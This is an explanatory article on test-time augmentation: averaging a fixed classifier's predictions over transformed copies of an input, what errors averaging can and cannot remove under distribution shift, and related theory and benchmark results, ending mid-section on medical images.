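# Test-time augmentation under distribution shift: when it helps and when it cannot fix errors

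## What test-time augmentation is, and the kinds of distribution shift

Test-time augmentation means making several altered copies of an input, running a trained machine-learning model on each copy and combining the predictions. Copies of a photograph might include a mirror image, a crop and a slight enlargement. Copies of a sentence might be paraphrases, and copies of a table row might have small changes to the numbers. The method does not change the model. Practitioners mostly use it to gain a little accuracy, but some also use it against distribution shift, which occurs when the data a model is used on differ from its training data.

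### One photograph, four views

Take a photograph of a fox at dusk and a classifier with three possible answers: fox, dog and cat. For any image the classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the three probabilities sum to one. On the untouched photograph it puts dog slightly ahead of fox, so a single run gives the wrong answer. Now add three more copies (the numbers are invented):

| View | Fox | Dog | Cat |
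|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Mirror image | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Slight enlargement | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Brighter copy | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Fox has the largest average, so the combined prediction is fox. Each copy is a *view*, and the untransformed original may count as one of the views, as it does here. The set of transformations that produces the views, together with their strengths, is the *augmentation policy*. In symbols, with *N* views,

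$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(T_i(x))_y ,\qquad \hat{y}=\arg\max_y\, p(y\mid x).$$

Here *x* is the input, *T*ᵢ is the *i*-th transformation, and *f*(*T*ᵢ(*x*))ᵧ is the probability that the fixed model *f* gives to class *y* on that view. The prediction ŷ is the class with the largest average. Averaging helps when the errors differ between views. It doesn't use the true label, so if the dusk light had pushed three of the four views firmly towards dog, the prediction would have been dog.

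The user must choose which views to make and how to combine the predictions, as Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) point out in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*. Their standard policy for images makes 30 views, from every combination of two flips (on or off), five crops (the centre and the corners) and three scales (the original size, 4% larger and 10% larger). Other policies draw transformations at random, so the average over *N* views only estimates the average over the whole policy. For some data, the relevant transformations form a short list and can all be used. Microscope images of tissue have no right way up, so Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, average over all eight rotations and reflections of a square, which makes the result the same whichever of the eight orientations the image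 arrived in.

### Averages and votes

The formula averages probabilities. There are two common alternatives, and in a close case the choice can change the answer.

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Logit averaging* takes the mean of each class's logits over the views and picks the class with the highest mean. Up to a constant for each view, a logit is the logarithm of a probability, so this is equivalent to multiplying each class's probabilities across the views and picking the class with the largest product. One view that gives a class a probability near zero can therefore prevent that class from being chosen. *Majority voting* uses only the top-ranked class from each view.

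Li, Cheng and Gu (2026), in *StableTTA*, illustrate the conflict with three views on which the three rules each give a different answer. To build such a case, suppose the first view gives fox 0.04, dog 0.95 and cat 0.01, and the second and third views each give fox 0.46, dog 0.05 and cat 0.49. Cat wins the vote, two to one. Dog has the highest average probability, at 0.35, against 0.33 for cat and 0.32 for fox. Fox has the largest product, about 0.0085, with dog and cat both near 0.0024, so logit averaging returns fox. Li and colleagues find that such disagreements are more likely when the logits differ widely across views.

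In practice, the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging logits usually makes little difference. In the tissue experiments of Chen and colleagues, the two gave the same mean gain to within 0.01 percentage points. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) reports somewhat better results for probabilities, while Li and colleagues consider logits generally more effective when all the predictions come from one model. Voting is worse than either. It lost about 30% of the gain in the tissue experiments, and *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025), which compared the rules on models that produce text from images, also found averaging consistently better. The likely reason is that voting gives a 51% preference the same weight as a 99% one.

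Papers differ in what they average, so it helps to check which average a results table uses. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) treats averaging probabilities as the standard definition, whereas Shanmugam and colleagues' "Mean" baseline averages logits.

### Where the practice came from

The method grew out of *multi-crop evaluation* in image classification. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues cut five patches from each test image, added the mirror image of each, and averaged their network's probabilities over the ten. Two years later, the winning entry in the ImageNet competition, described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), used 144 crops per image. For a single network, the crops reduced the top-5 error (the share of images whose true class is missing from the model's five best guesses) by 2.18 percentage points, to 7.89%. Taking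 the maximum over crops instead of the average did worse. The paper notes that so many crops may be unnecessary, because the benefit of adding more soon becomes marginal.

An alternative to crops was *dense evaluation*, which slides the network across the whole image and averages its outputs. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports that one network had a top-1 error of 24.8% with dense evaluation, 24.6% with multiple crops and 24.4% with both. Li and colleagues surveyed published ImageNet results and found that the gains from test-time augmentation were also small, usually under two percentage points, for 5 to more than 100 times the computation. DenseNet-121, one of the networks they list, went from 74.98% to 76.39% accuracy with ten crops.

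Predicting from *N* views takes *N* runs of the model. Running the extra views only when the first prediction is uncertain reduces the computation. On a tissue dataset with 31 classes, Chen and colleagues augmented 21% of the images this way and kept about 85% of the full gain for their specialist models.

All the ImageNet figures above come from that dataset's own validation images, which closely resemble the training images. Averaging over views raises accuracy slightly on this familiar data, but the figures don't measure whether it recovers accuracy lost to a distribution shift.

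### Two neighbouring techniques

Data augmentation during training uses the same kinds of transformation. The developer adds mirrored, cropped or recoloured copies to the training set, hoping that the model will learn *invariance*, meaning that it gives the same prediction before and after the transformation. Test-time augmentation approximates invariance by averaging predictions, without changing the model's weights.

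Training-time and test-time augmentation can be combined, though they overlap. Chen and colleagues tested six general-purpose image networks on tissue images. When the network was frozen and only a final layer was fitted to the images, averaging over eight views added 1.28 percentage points of class-averaged accuracy. When the whole network was retrained with random flips and rotations, averaging added 0.80 points. Retraining also raised accuracy before averaging from 71.5% to 79.9%, so the gain may have shrunk partly because fewer errors remained. A policy that works in training may also not suit prediction. According to *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, RandAugment, a very strong training policy, might not reliably improve accuracy at test time, unlike plain flips and crops.

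*Test-time adaptation* does change the model at deployment. It uses unlabelled test inputs to adjust the weights or the normalization statistics, which are the stored means and variances a network uses to rescale its internal signals. It is easy to confuse with test-time augmentation, partly because researchers abbreviate both as TTA. Some methods also fall between the two. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) starts from the average over views in the formula above, but then updates the weights before the model predicts. Li and colleagues call StableTTA an adaptation method even though it involves no training.

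### Three kinds of distribution shift

A dataset pairs inputs *x* with labels *y*, and one can write the joint probability of a pair in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of shift, which correspond to changes in different parts of this expression.

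In *covariate shift*, the input distribution *p*(*x*) changes, but the rule *p*(*y* | *x*) that links input to label stays the same. For example, a diagnostic model might be trained on one hospital's scans and then used on scans from another hospital with different equipment. The images look different, but a doctor would read them by the same criteria.

*Label shift* is a change in *p*(*y*), the frequencies of the classes, while the appearance of each class stays the same. For example, a bird-identification app might be trained only on photographs taken in summer. In winter, swallows look the same but are much rarer.

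In *concept shift*, the rule *p*(*y* | *x*) itself changes. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) mentions stock-market prediction, where the relationship between the variables can change suddenly and sometimes permanently. Indicators that used to precede a rise may now precede a fall.

Real shifts often combine several kinds. The second hospital may have both different scanners and sicker patients, which adds label shift to covariate shift. The distinction still matters because every transformation in an augmentation policy acts on *x*, so a benefit is most plausible under covariate shift. The common image benchmarks mainly contain this kind of shift.

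### The test sets

Most of the image benchmarks build on CIFAR-10, which has tiny colour images in ten classes, or ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. PACS and Office-Home are separate collections, and researchers usually train on some of their image styles and test on another.

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 test images with 19 types of artificial corruption, each at five severities |
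| CIFAR-10.1 | About 2,000 new photographs, collected to match the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as possible |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images with 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption, each at five severities |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs of ImageNet classes that standard networks tend to get wrong |
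| PACS | Seven classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches |
| Office-Home | 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs |

Each corrupted image in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C has a clean version, so any loss of accuracy between the two comes from the corruption. In ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A, the style, background and choice of objects all differ from the training data at once, so it is harder to tell which difference caused an error.

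Results on the corruption benchmarks often appear as *mean corruption error* (mCE). For each corruption *c*, one adds up the model's error rates *E* over the five severities *s* and divides by the same sum for a reference model. The average of these ratios over the set *C* of corruptions is the score:

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\,f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\,\text{ref}}_{s,c}}.$$

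A value of 1 (reported as 100 in many papers) means that the model does as badly as the reference, and lower is better. Dividing by the reference model's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. But mCE combines mild and severe versions of each corruption into a single number, so an improvement in mCE alone is not enough to tell whether a method still works when the shift is large.

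### The claim about known factors

The most explicit claim about what test-time augmentation can do comes from a survey by Adhikarla and colleagues, who write that it can mitigate an unseen shift only when the shift comes from "factors that are known to the model". For example, they say it can help a model that has learned to classify buildings and houses handle pictures of them from other angles or in other lighting. They add that test-time augmentation may not prevent errors if the shift is too large.

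The claim is plausible, and Zhang and colleagues give a reason for it, noting that invariances from training are not guaranteed to hold once the data shift. If fog covers a street scene, for example, every view is a crop or mirror image of the foggy picture, because the clean one is not available. If the model cannot classify foggy street scenes correctly, these extra views may not help.

But the survey has no experiment of its own to test this claim, and the successes it cites from other papers do not test it either. They include a gain of up to 1.1 points of average precision on COCO, a standard image collection for object detection, and a rise from 50.7 to 55.8 in mean average precision for a detector called YOLOv5x. As the survey reports them, neither result compares a small shift with a large one, or a familiar factor with an unfamiliar one.

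Adhikarla and colleagues also do not say how large is too large, or what makes a factor known. "Known" could mean that the factor varied in the training data, or only that the model predicts well on enough of the views. Researchers need to settle this before looking at the results. Otherwise they could use the result itself to decide whether the factor was known, and no experiment could contradict the claim.

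## Which errors averaging can remove

Some limits of test-time augmentation are a matter of arithmetic, and they hold whether or not the data have shifted. Take a classifier with two classes, so that the class with more than 0.5 wins. On some input it gives the true class 0.45, which makes it wrong, but only just. Here are two invented cases that start from that same prediction and differ only in the other views:

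| True-class probability | Original | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 | View 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Input B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.396 |

Averaging corrects the error on input A, although two of the five views are wrong. On input B, the error remains and the model's confidence in the wrong class rises from 0.55 to 0.604. The original prediction does not indicate which case applies.

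### Average error minus spread

Call the correct value *t* (here 1, for the true class), the prediction on view *i* *p*ᵢ, and the average prediction *p̄*. The error on each view splits into two parts, the view's distance from the average and the average's distance from the correct value:

$$p_i-t=(p_i-\bar p)+(\bar p-t).$$

Now square both sides and take the mean over the *N* views. The cross term contains the sum of the deviations *p*ᵢ − *p̄*, which is zero for any average, so it drops out. Rearranging the rest gives

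$$(\bar p-t)^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(p_i-t)^2-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(p_i-\bar p)^2 .$$

In words, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the views minus their spread. Krogh and Vedelsby proved this in 1994 for groups of separate models, and it applies equally to several views passed through one model. For the two inputs above, the numbers are:

| | Average error of the views | Spread | Error of the average | Error of the original |
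|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.2070 | 0.0134 | 0.1936 | 0.3025 |
| Input B | 0.3691 | 0.0043 | 0.3648 | 0.3025 |

The spread can't be negative, so the averaged prediction is never worse than the views are on average. But practitioners want to know whether it beats the prediction on the untransformed input, and the identity doesn't guarantee that. It does so only when the spread exceeds the amount by which the views are, on average, worse than the original. On input B that amount is 0.0666, about fifteen times the spread, so averaging makes the prediction worse than the original even though the guarantee holds (0.3648 is below 0.3691).

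Most of the improvement on input A (0.0955) comes from the other views being better than the original on average. The spread adds 0.0134.

Averaging over transformed inputs often beats using the original input in practice. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) reports cases where averaging a network's internal features in this way gave better results than using the original input's features, with the same network and final classifier.

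### What the identity does not cover

The identity holds only for squared error and a plain average. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) object that people often cite it as the reason all ensembles (groups of predictors whose outputs are combined) work. They derive a counterpart for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, but it applies to predictions combined by a normalised geometric mean, which logit averaging computes.

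Accuracy has no such decomposition. Wood and colleagues find that the effect of disagreement on accuracy depends on the labels, so the same amount of disagreement can help on one dataset and hurt on another. Averaging can even reduce squared error while lowering accuracy. For example, if it moves the true-class probability from 0.52 to 0.49 on one input and from 0.10 to 0.40 on another, the total squared error falls by more than a third, but the number of correct predictions drops from one to zero.

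Averaging commonly turns correct predictions into wrong ones. In *When and Why Test-Time Augmentation Works*, an earlier version of their paper on aggregation, Shanmugam and colleagues counted the predictions that averaging corrected and those that it spoiled. Averaging nearly always corrected more than it spoiled. But for ResNet-18, a small image network, on ImageNet, a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed came out wrong.

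A two-view result from Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, makes the trade-off concrete. The original and one altered copy each name one of two classes, and a disagreement counts as a tie. Let *e*₀ be the error rate on originals, *e*₁ the error rate on copies, and *d* the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Rewritten in these terms, their formula for the change in error is

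$$\frac{e_1-e_0}{2}-\frac{d}{4}.$$

If the model gets 20% of originals and 25% of copies wrong, averaging lowers the error as long as the two predictions disagree on more than 10% of inputs. The threshold is this low because squared error counts a tie as only a quarter of a full mistake. If a coin flip settled the ties, each would count as half a mistake on average, the *d* term would vanish, and the pair would beat the original only if the model were more accurate on the copies than on the originals.

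### Errors that the views share

All the views come from one input and go through one model, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that, across inputs, the error on each view has mean *b* and variance σ², and that the errors on any two views have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are linearly unrelated, and 1 means that they move in step. The variance of the average is then the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, divided by *N*²:

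$$\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

The share of the variance that remains after averaging is:

| Correlation between views | 5 views | 30 views | Unlimited views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 81% | 80% |

With a correlation of 0.8, even unlimited views remove only 20% of the variance, and the first five views already remove 16%.

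Averaging does not change the mean error *b*. The expected squared error of the average is *b*² plus the variance above. This is a simple case of the bias-variance-covariance decomposition that *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) sets out for ensembles. If a shift makes the model underrate the true class by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8 between the errors on different views, one view has an expected squared error of 0.13, and averaging unlimited views reduces it to 0.122.

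There are two kinds of *systematic error*, meaning error that most views share. A model that scores every fox photographed at dusk too low has a mean error. A model that misclassifies one fox because a branch hides its ears has an error specific to that picture, but views still share it because the branch also appears in the mirror image and the enlargement. The correlation ρ captures this second kind.

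In Bai and colleagues' experiments, accuracy flattens as the formula predicts. They generated new versions of each test image with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) and averaged the network's features over these and the original. The task was to sort images into five classes that the network had not trained on, given one labelled example of each. With no generated images, one of their networks got 63.31% right. One, two and three generated images raised this to 67.08%, 69.04% and 69.25%, so the third added only 0.21 points. Part of the flattening occurs because they give the original half the total weight however many images they generate.

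### What Kimura's theorems assume

*Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* (Kimura, 2024) works out this mathematics for test-time augmentation, using squared error and a model that outputs a number.

The first theorem states that the expected error of the averaged prediction is at most the average error of the individual predictions. This is the same guarantee that the identity gives, with the same gap. Kimura requires the policy to include the untransformed input, but the bound is still the average error over all views, not the error on the untransformed input alone. The phrase "the average error of an original model" in the paper's summary is easy to misread on this point.

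The second theorem is much stronger. If the errors have mean zero (*b* = 0) and are uncorrelated between views (ρ = 0), averaging *m* views divides the expected error by *m*, so ten views would remove 90% of it.

A classifier that outputs probabilities cannot realistically meet these assumptions. Its predicted probability can only be too low when the correct value is 1 and too high when it is 0, so the errors on two views of the same input never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative. The theorem requires this product to average zero, which would happen only if at least one view in every pair were exactly right on practically every input. The theorem suits numerical predictions, such as a patient's age from a scan, where one view can err upwards and another downwards.

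Kimura also derives the best weights for a weighted average. Let Γ be the matrix whose entry Γᵢⱼ is the expected product of the errors on views *i* and *j*. Then

$$w_i=\frac{\sum_j(\Gamma^{-1})_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_j(\Gamma^{-1})_{kj}} .$$

With the right weights, a weighted average can't have a higher expected squared error than the original prediction, because it could put all the weight on the original. But those weights depend on Γ, which takes labelled data to compute and can change under a shift. Kimura also notes that Γ is often nearly singular, because the predictions all come from the same model and their errors are highly correlated. Small mistakes in estimating Γ can then produce very different weights.

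High correlation also makes some views redundant. Kimura simulated random Γ matrices and checked how often the error would stay the same or fall if one view were dropped. This happened in about 38% of trials at a correlation of 0.33 and about 49% at 0.99. These matrices did not come from a real classifier, so the percentages only illustrate the tendency. (Readers who consult the paper should note that its Proposition 2 adds the spread to the error. The equation just before it correctly subtracts it.)

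### Voting, and what more views converge on

With majority voting, the outcome depends on whether the model is right on more than half of the views. Suppose there are two classes and 11 independent views. If the model is right on each view 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but this drops to about 25% if the model is right on each view only 40% of the time. With 101 views, the figures are roughly 98% and 2%.

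The 60% has to hold for the particular input, and a test-set average can hide wide variation between inputs. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the views for half of the inputs and on 40% for the other half, which still averages 60%. Voting over 11 views then gets about 99% of the easier inputs and 25% of the harder ones right, or 62% overall, which is hardly better than using a single view.

Averaging probabilities works in much the same way. If the policy draws transformations at random, the average over *N* views converges on the average prediction over the whole policy,

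$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(T_i(x))_y\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_T\big[f(T(x))_y\big],$$

and the typical distance between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. The true label appears nowhere in this limit. Suppose a policy's predictions for the true class have a mean of 0.396 and a standard deviation of 0.065, as the five views of input B do. Five random views typically land within about 0.03 of 0.396, and five hundred within about 0.003. The larger number gives a more precise estimate of a wrong answer.

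When the average over all views gives the wrong prediction for an input, averaging only a few views sometimes gives the right one by chance. Adding views makes this less likely, so it can lower accuracy. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) reports such a drop on medical images.

### Exact symmetries

There is one condition under which averaging can be compared directly with the untransformed input. Suppose that mirrored images are exactly as common in the data as their originals and have the same labels, so that mirroring the whole collection would leave its statistics unchanged. The model's expected error on mirrored images must then equal its expected error on originals. If this holds for every transformation in the policy, the average error of the views is the same as the error of the original, and the identity becomes

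$$\text{error of the average}=\text{error of the original}-\text{average spread},$$

where all three are averages over inputs. Averaging can still spoil individual predictions, but it can't raise the expected squared error, and it lowers it whenever the model's predictions differ between views.

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, prove a general version for transformations that form a *group*, meaning that applying two in a row gives another member of the set and each has an inverse in the set. The eight rotations and reflections of a square are an example. If these transformations leave the data distribution exactly unchanged, averaging a function over them preserves its mean and reduces its variance by the average variance of its outputs across transformed copies of an input. The paper is mainly about training, but the result applies to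 any function of the data, including a trained model's output. Because the mean is unchanged, averaging neither adds bias nor removes any the model already had.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, describe more exactly what goes and what stays. When the input distribution is symmetric, one can write any model *f* as a sum

$$f=s+a,$$

where *s* gives the same output on every transformed copy of an input and *a* averages to zero over the copies. Averaging over the group removes *a* and leaves *s*, which is the closest symmetric function to *f*. If the correct answer doesn't depend on the transformation, *a* is pure error and removing it is pure gain. Whatever is wrong with *s* remains.

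Fog is a distribution shift that leaves the mirror symmetry of street scenes more or less intact, because a mirrored foggy street is about as likely as the original. Averaging over mirror images will therefore still remove errors that depend on which side of the road a pedestrian is on. If the model misses pedestrians in fog on either side, that error is part of *s*, and averaging doesn't remove it.

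The size of *a* depends on how much of the symmetry the model has already learned. For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the gain exactly. With *n* training examples, *d* independent normally distributed inputs and noise of variance σ², the expected reduction in test error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 k}{n-d-1}\qquad (n>d+1),$$

where *k* is the number of independent directions in the model that averaging eliminates. Take ten inputs whose order can be reversed without changing the answer. Averaging then eliminates five of the model's ten directions. With noise of variance 1, the gain is 0.25 for 31 training examples and 0.05 for 111. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) establishes a strict gain for kernel ridge regression, a more flexible relative of linear regression.

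Shanmugam and colleagues saw the same tendency in a neural network. They trained a flower classifier on 1,020 images and then added more training images. Once the training set had grown by 60–70%, the gain from averaging was almost zero. They also compared several networks and found that those whose predictions changed least between views gained least. A small gain can therefore mean that the model already handles the transformations well. It can also mean, as on input B, that the views share an error.

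### Approximate and wrong symmetries

Most transformations in an image policy are not exact symmetries. Crops, for example, don't form a group, because a crop discards part of the image and can't be undone. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023) points out that averaging over a set of transformations still makes sense without a group. But the guarantee above also requires the transformed images to have the same distribution as the originals, and photographs enlarged by 10% have a slightly different distribution from ordinary photographs.

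For such cases Chen, Dobriban and Lee find a trade-off between lower variance and added bias. Averaging changes the expected squared error by an amount between

$$-S-W(W+2B+4M)\quad\text{and}\quad -S+W(W+2B+4M).$$

Here *S* is the average spread, *B* is the size of the model's existing bias, and *M* is the largest possible output value. *W* measures how much the distribution of the model's outputs on transformed inputs differs from the distribution of its outputs on the originals. When the symmetry is exact, *W* is zero and the error falls by *S*.

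The guarantee weakens quickly as *W* grows. When the bound is applied to true-class probabilities within one class, *M* is 1. If input A's spread of 0.0134 and bias of 0.44 are typical, the bound then guarantees an improvement only when *W* is below about 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. Because this is a worst-case bound, averaging can still help when *W* is much larger, but confirming that requires an experiment.

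Some transformations change the correct answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, sort the cases by what happens to a particular input. (*Equivariance* is a generalisation of invariance in which the output may change along with the input in a predictable way.) Consider turning a printed digit upside down:

- A 0 is still a 0, so the symmetry is *correct* there.
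- A 6 becomes a 9, a digit that also occurs in the data with a different label, so the symmetry is *incorrect*.
- A 4 becomes a shape that doesn't occur in the data at all, and the symmetry is *extrinsic*.

When the assumed symmetry is incorrect, an invariant model's error cannot fall below a certain minimum. A model that is invariant to a group must give every transformed copy of an input the same label, so at best it chooses the most common label among the copies and gets the rest wrong. In one of the paper's examples, two inputs that transform into each other have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 and different labels, so any invariant model is wrong at least 30% of the time. For numerical predictions, the minimum squared error is the variance of the correct answer over the transformed copies. These limits apply to test-time augmentation that averages equally over a whole group, because the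 averaged model is exactly invariant. A policy that gives the original input extra weight can avoid them.

If all ten digits are equally common, a classifier that cannot tell 6 from 9 gets at least 10% of its answers wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a network with built-in invariance to the eight rotations and reflections, and it got 92.5% of printed digits right, against 96.62% for an ordinary network. That is slightly better than the theoretical limit of 90%, probably because an upside-down 9 is not quite a 6 in some fonts. Accuracy on 6s fell from 94.93% to 63.08%. On handwritten digits, accuracy on 2s also fell, from 98.62% to 91.84%, because a flipped 2 can look like a 5. Cropping can also change the correct label of a photograph, by cutting out the object that the label refers to.

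The effect of extrinsic symmetry is harder to predict. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which introduced the three categories, suggested that it might help a model learn. Wang, Zhu and colleagues show that it can also hurt performance. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, in a workspace whose two sides were different shades of grey. Mirroring the scene produced arrangements of shades that never occurred in the task. An ordinary network succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a network with built-in mirror symmetry.

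That experiment concerns training. At test time the model is already fixed, and an extrinsic view is unlike anything in its training data, so the symmetry theorems give no information about how accurate the model will be on it. A distribution shift can cause the same problem even when the symmetry is correct. Averaging over eight orientations is still valid for tissue under a new stain, but a model that has never seen that stain may give the same wrong answer for all eight, and averaging would not correct it.

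## What it means for a model to know part of a shift

A model trained on rotated tissue slides may know rotation but not a new stain. Adhikarla and colleagues claim that test-time augmentation works for factors "known to the model", and whether that is true depends on what "known" means.

### Three readings

Call the undisturbed input *x*, the shift *c* and a transformation *T*. The deployed model receives *c*(*x*), and each view is *T*(*c*(*x*)). A transformation could count as known in three ways:

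- *Known from training*: the developer used *T* to augment the training data.
- *Known on clean inputs*: the model usually classifies *T*(*x*) correctly, whether or not *T* was part of its training.
- *Known on shifted inputs*: the model classifies *T*(*c*(*x*)) correctly.

These can come apart. Suppose a classifier trained on well-lit photographs goes into a camera that underexposes everything, and the policy contains mirroring and strong brightening (the numbers are invented):

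| View | Used in training | Accuracy on well-lit photographs | Accuracy on dark photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | n/a | 90% | 55% |
| Mirror image | Yes | 90% | 55% |
| Strong brightening | No | 60% | 84% |

The model learned to handle mirrored versions of clean images in training, but averaging its predictions over mirror images would probably change little here. Brightening helps because it roughly undoes the shift, even though it never occurred in training and washes out a well-lit photograph.

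From here on, a shift is *partly known* if the model predicts well on a sufficient share of the views made from the shifted input. Requiring only one correct view would count almost every image as known, because such a view is almost always available. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) enlarged or shrank images before classifying them and used the true label to pick the best zoom. Only 0.39% of ImageNet images then remained that none of the tested networks ever got right. Some of those successes are probably luck, since a network with many attempts at an image will sometimes hit the right class by accident.

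The share of views that must be classified correctly depends on how the predictions are combined. Majority voting between two classes requires more than half. With more classes, a smaller share can be enough if the wrong votes are split, as when four correct votes for fox beat three for dog and three for cat. When probabilities are averaged, a few confident correct predictions can outweigh a larger number of low-confidence wrong ones.

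### Training on a transformation does not make it a good view

"Known from training" is a poor predictor, though it is the most convenient reading because a developer can look up the training policy without running anything.

*Greedy Policy Search* (Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) tested an EfficientNet-B2 trained on ImageNet with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions. It compared test-time views made with RandAugment to views made with plain rescaling, crops and flips. The plain views gave higher accuracy, including when predictions were averaged over many views.

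They also trained three networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes, using their own strong variant of RandAugment. It applies three transformations to each image, including rotations of up to 60°. The accuracies were:

| Dataset and network | Single prediction | Crops and flips, 100 views | Training policy, 5 views | Training policy, 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
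| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-110 | 97.17% | 97.61% | 96.12% | 97.13% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 96.86% | 97.23% | 95.48% | 96.75% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 98.04% | 98.45% | 97.49% | 98.12% |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-110 | 81.67% | 83.21% | 79.89% | 83.21% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 78.07% | 81.30% | 77.21% | 81.72% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 84.06% | 85.53% | 82.46% | 86.12% |

With five views, the training policy made all six results worse than a single prediction. With 100 views, it still did worse than crops and flips on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it matched them for one network and beat them for the other two. This is consistent with how averaging works, since strong distortions raise both the average error of the views and their spread, and averaging only a few views gives only part of the benefit possible from that spread. The results show that a policy is not necessarily safe at test time just because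 the model trained on it, but they don't justify ruling out the training policy at test time altogether.

Training and testing might call for different distortion strengths because the network has labels only during training. It can get a badly distorted training image wrong and still learn from it, because the label corrects the mistake. At test time nothing corrects the mistake, and it goes into the average. The same problem can affect AugMix, another mixture of distortions, whose views can harm models trained on it.

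Strength also matters within a single type of transformation. Miao, Rainforth and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances*, applied ten random crops to fixed ImageNet networks. Random cropping is a standard part of ImageNet training, yet accuracy fell from 80.43% to 79.60% for ResNet-50 and from 69.73% to 67.87% for ResNet-18. Molchanov and colleagues, however, found that ten random crops and flips raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.21% to 80.32%. The two teams used different versions of the network, and probably different crop sizes.

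Miao and colleagues then trained a small extra network to choose where to crop each image. It was rewarded for crops that the classifier got right and for variety, so that it would not settle on a single crop. Ten crops chosen this way raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 81.18%, and the same cropping network raised ResNet-18's to 70.96% without any retraining. Whether cropping helps evidently depends on which crops one takes from each image, and a training policy doesn't contain that information.

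A model also doesn't need to have trained on a transformation to cope with it. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation* (2026), a robot-control model trained without image augmentation succeeded in 86.6% of trials with normal camera images and 86.3% with slightly altered brightness and white balance. Molchanov and colleagues likewise found that networks trained only on crops and flips could benefit from some transformations they hadn't trained on.

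A model that has fully learned a transformation gains nothing from averaging over it. Li and colleagues consider flips and crops unnecessary at test time for this reason, since models are already insensitive to them. They also advise against strong rotations and translations, which make the outputs vary too much. On this view, the useful transformations are those the model has only partly learned.

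In practice, models trained with certain augmentations can still gain from using the same ones at test time. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports that its method raised such models' scores from 74.09 to 77.27 on tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital and from 64.60 to 68.84 on online comments. On bird calls, the gain of 0.71 was smaller than its reported uncertainty of 0.96. The method uses the augmented copies to find and reduce misleading features, so these gains don't show what plain averaging would have achieved.

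### A test on small medical images

The clearest failure of test-time augmentation on unshifted data comes from Medeiros, who applied it to three medical image datasets from the MedMNIST benchmark. PathMNIST has nine classes of colorectal tissue, DermaMNIST has seven classes of skin lesions, and BloodMNIST has eight classes of blood cells. All the images are in colour and only 28 by 28 pixels.

Medeiros trained four models from scratch on each collection, without augmentation:

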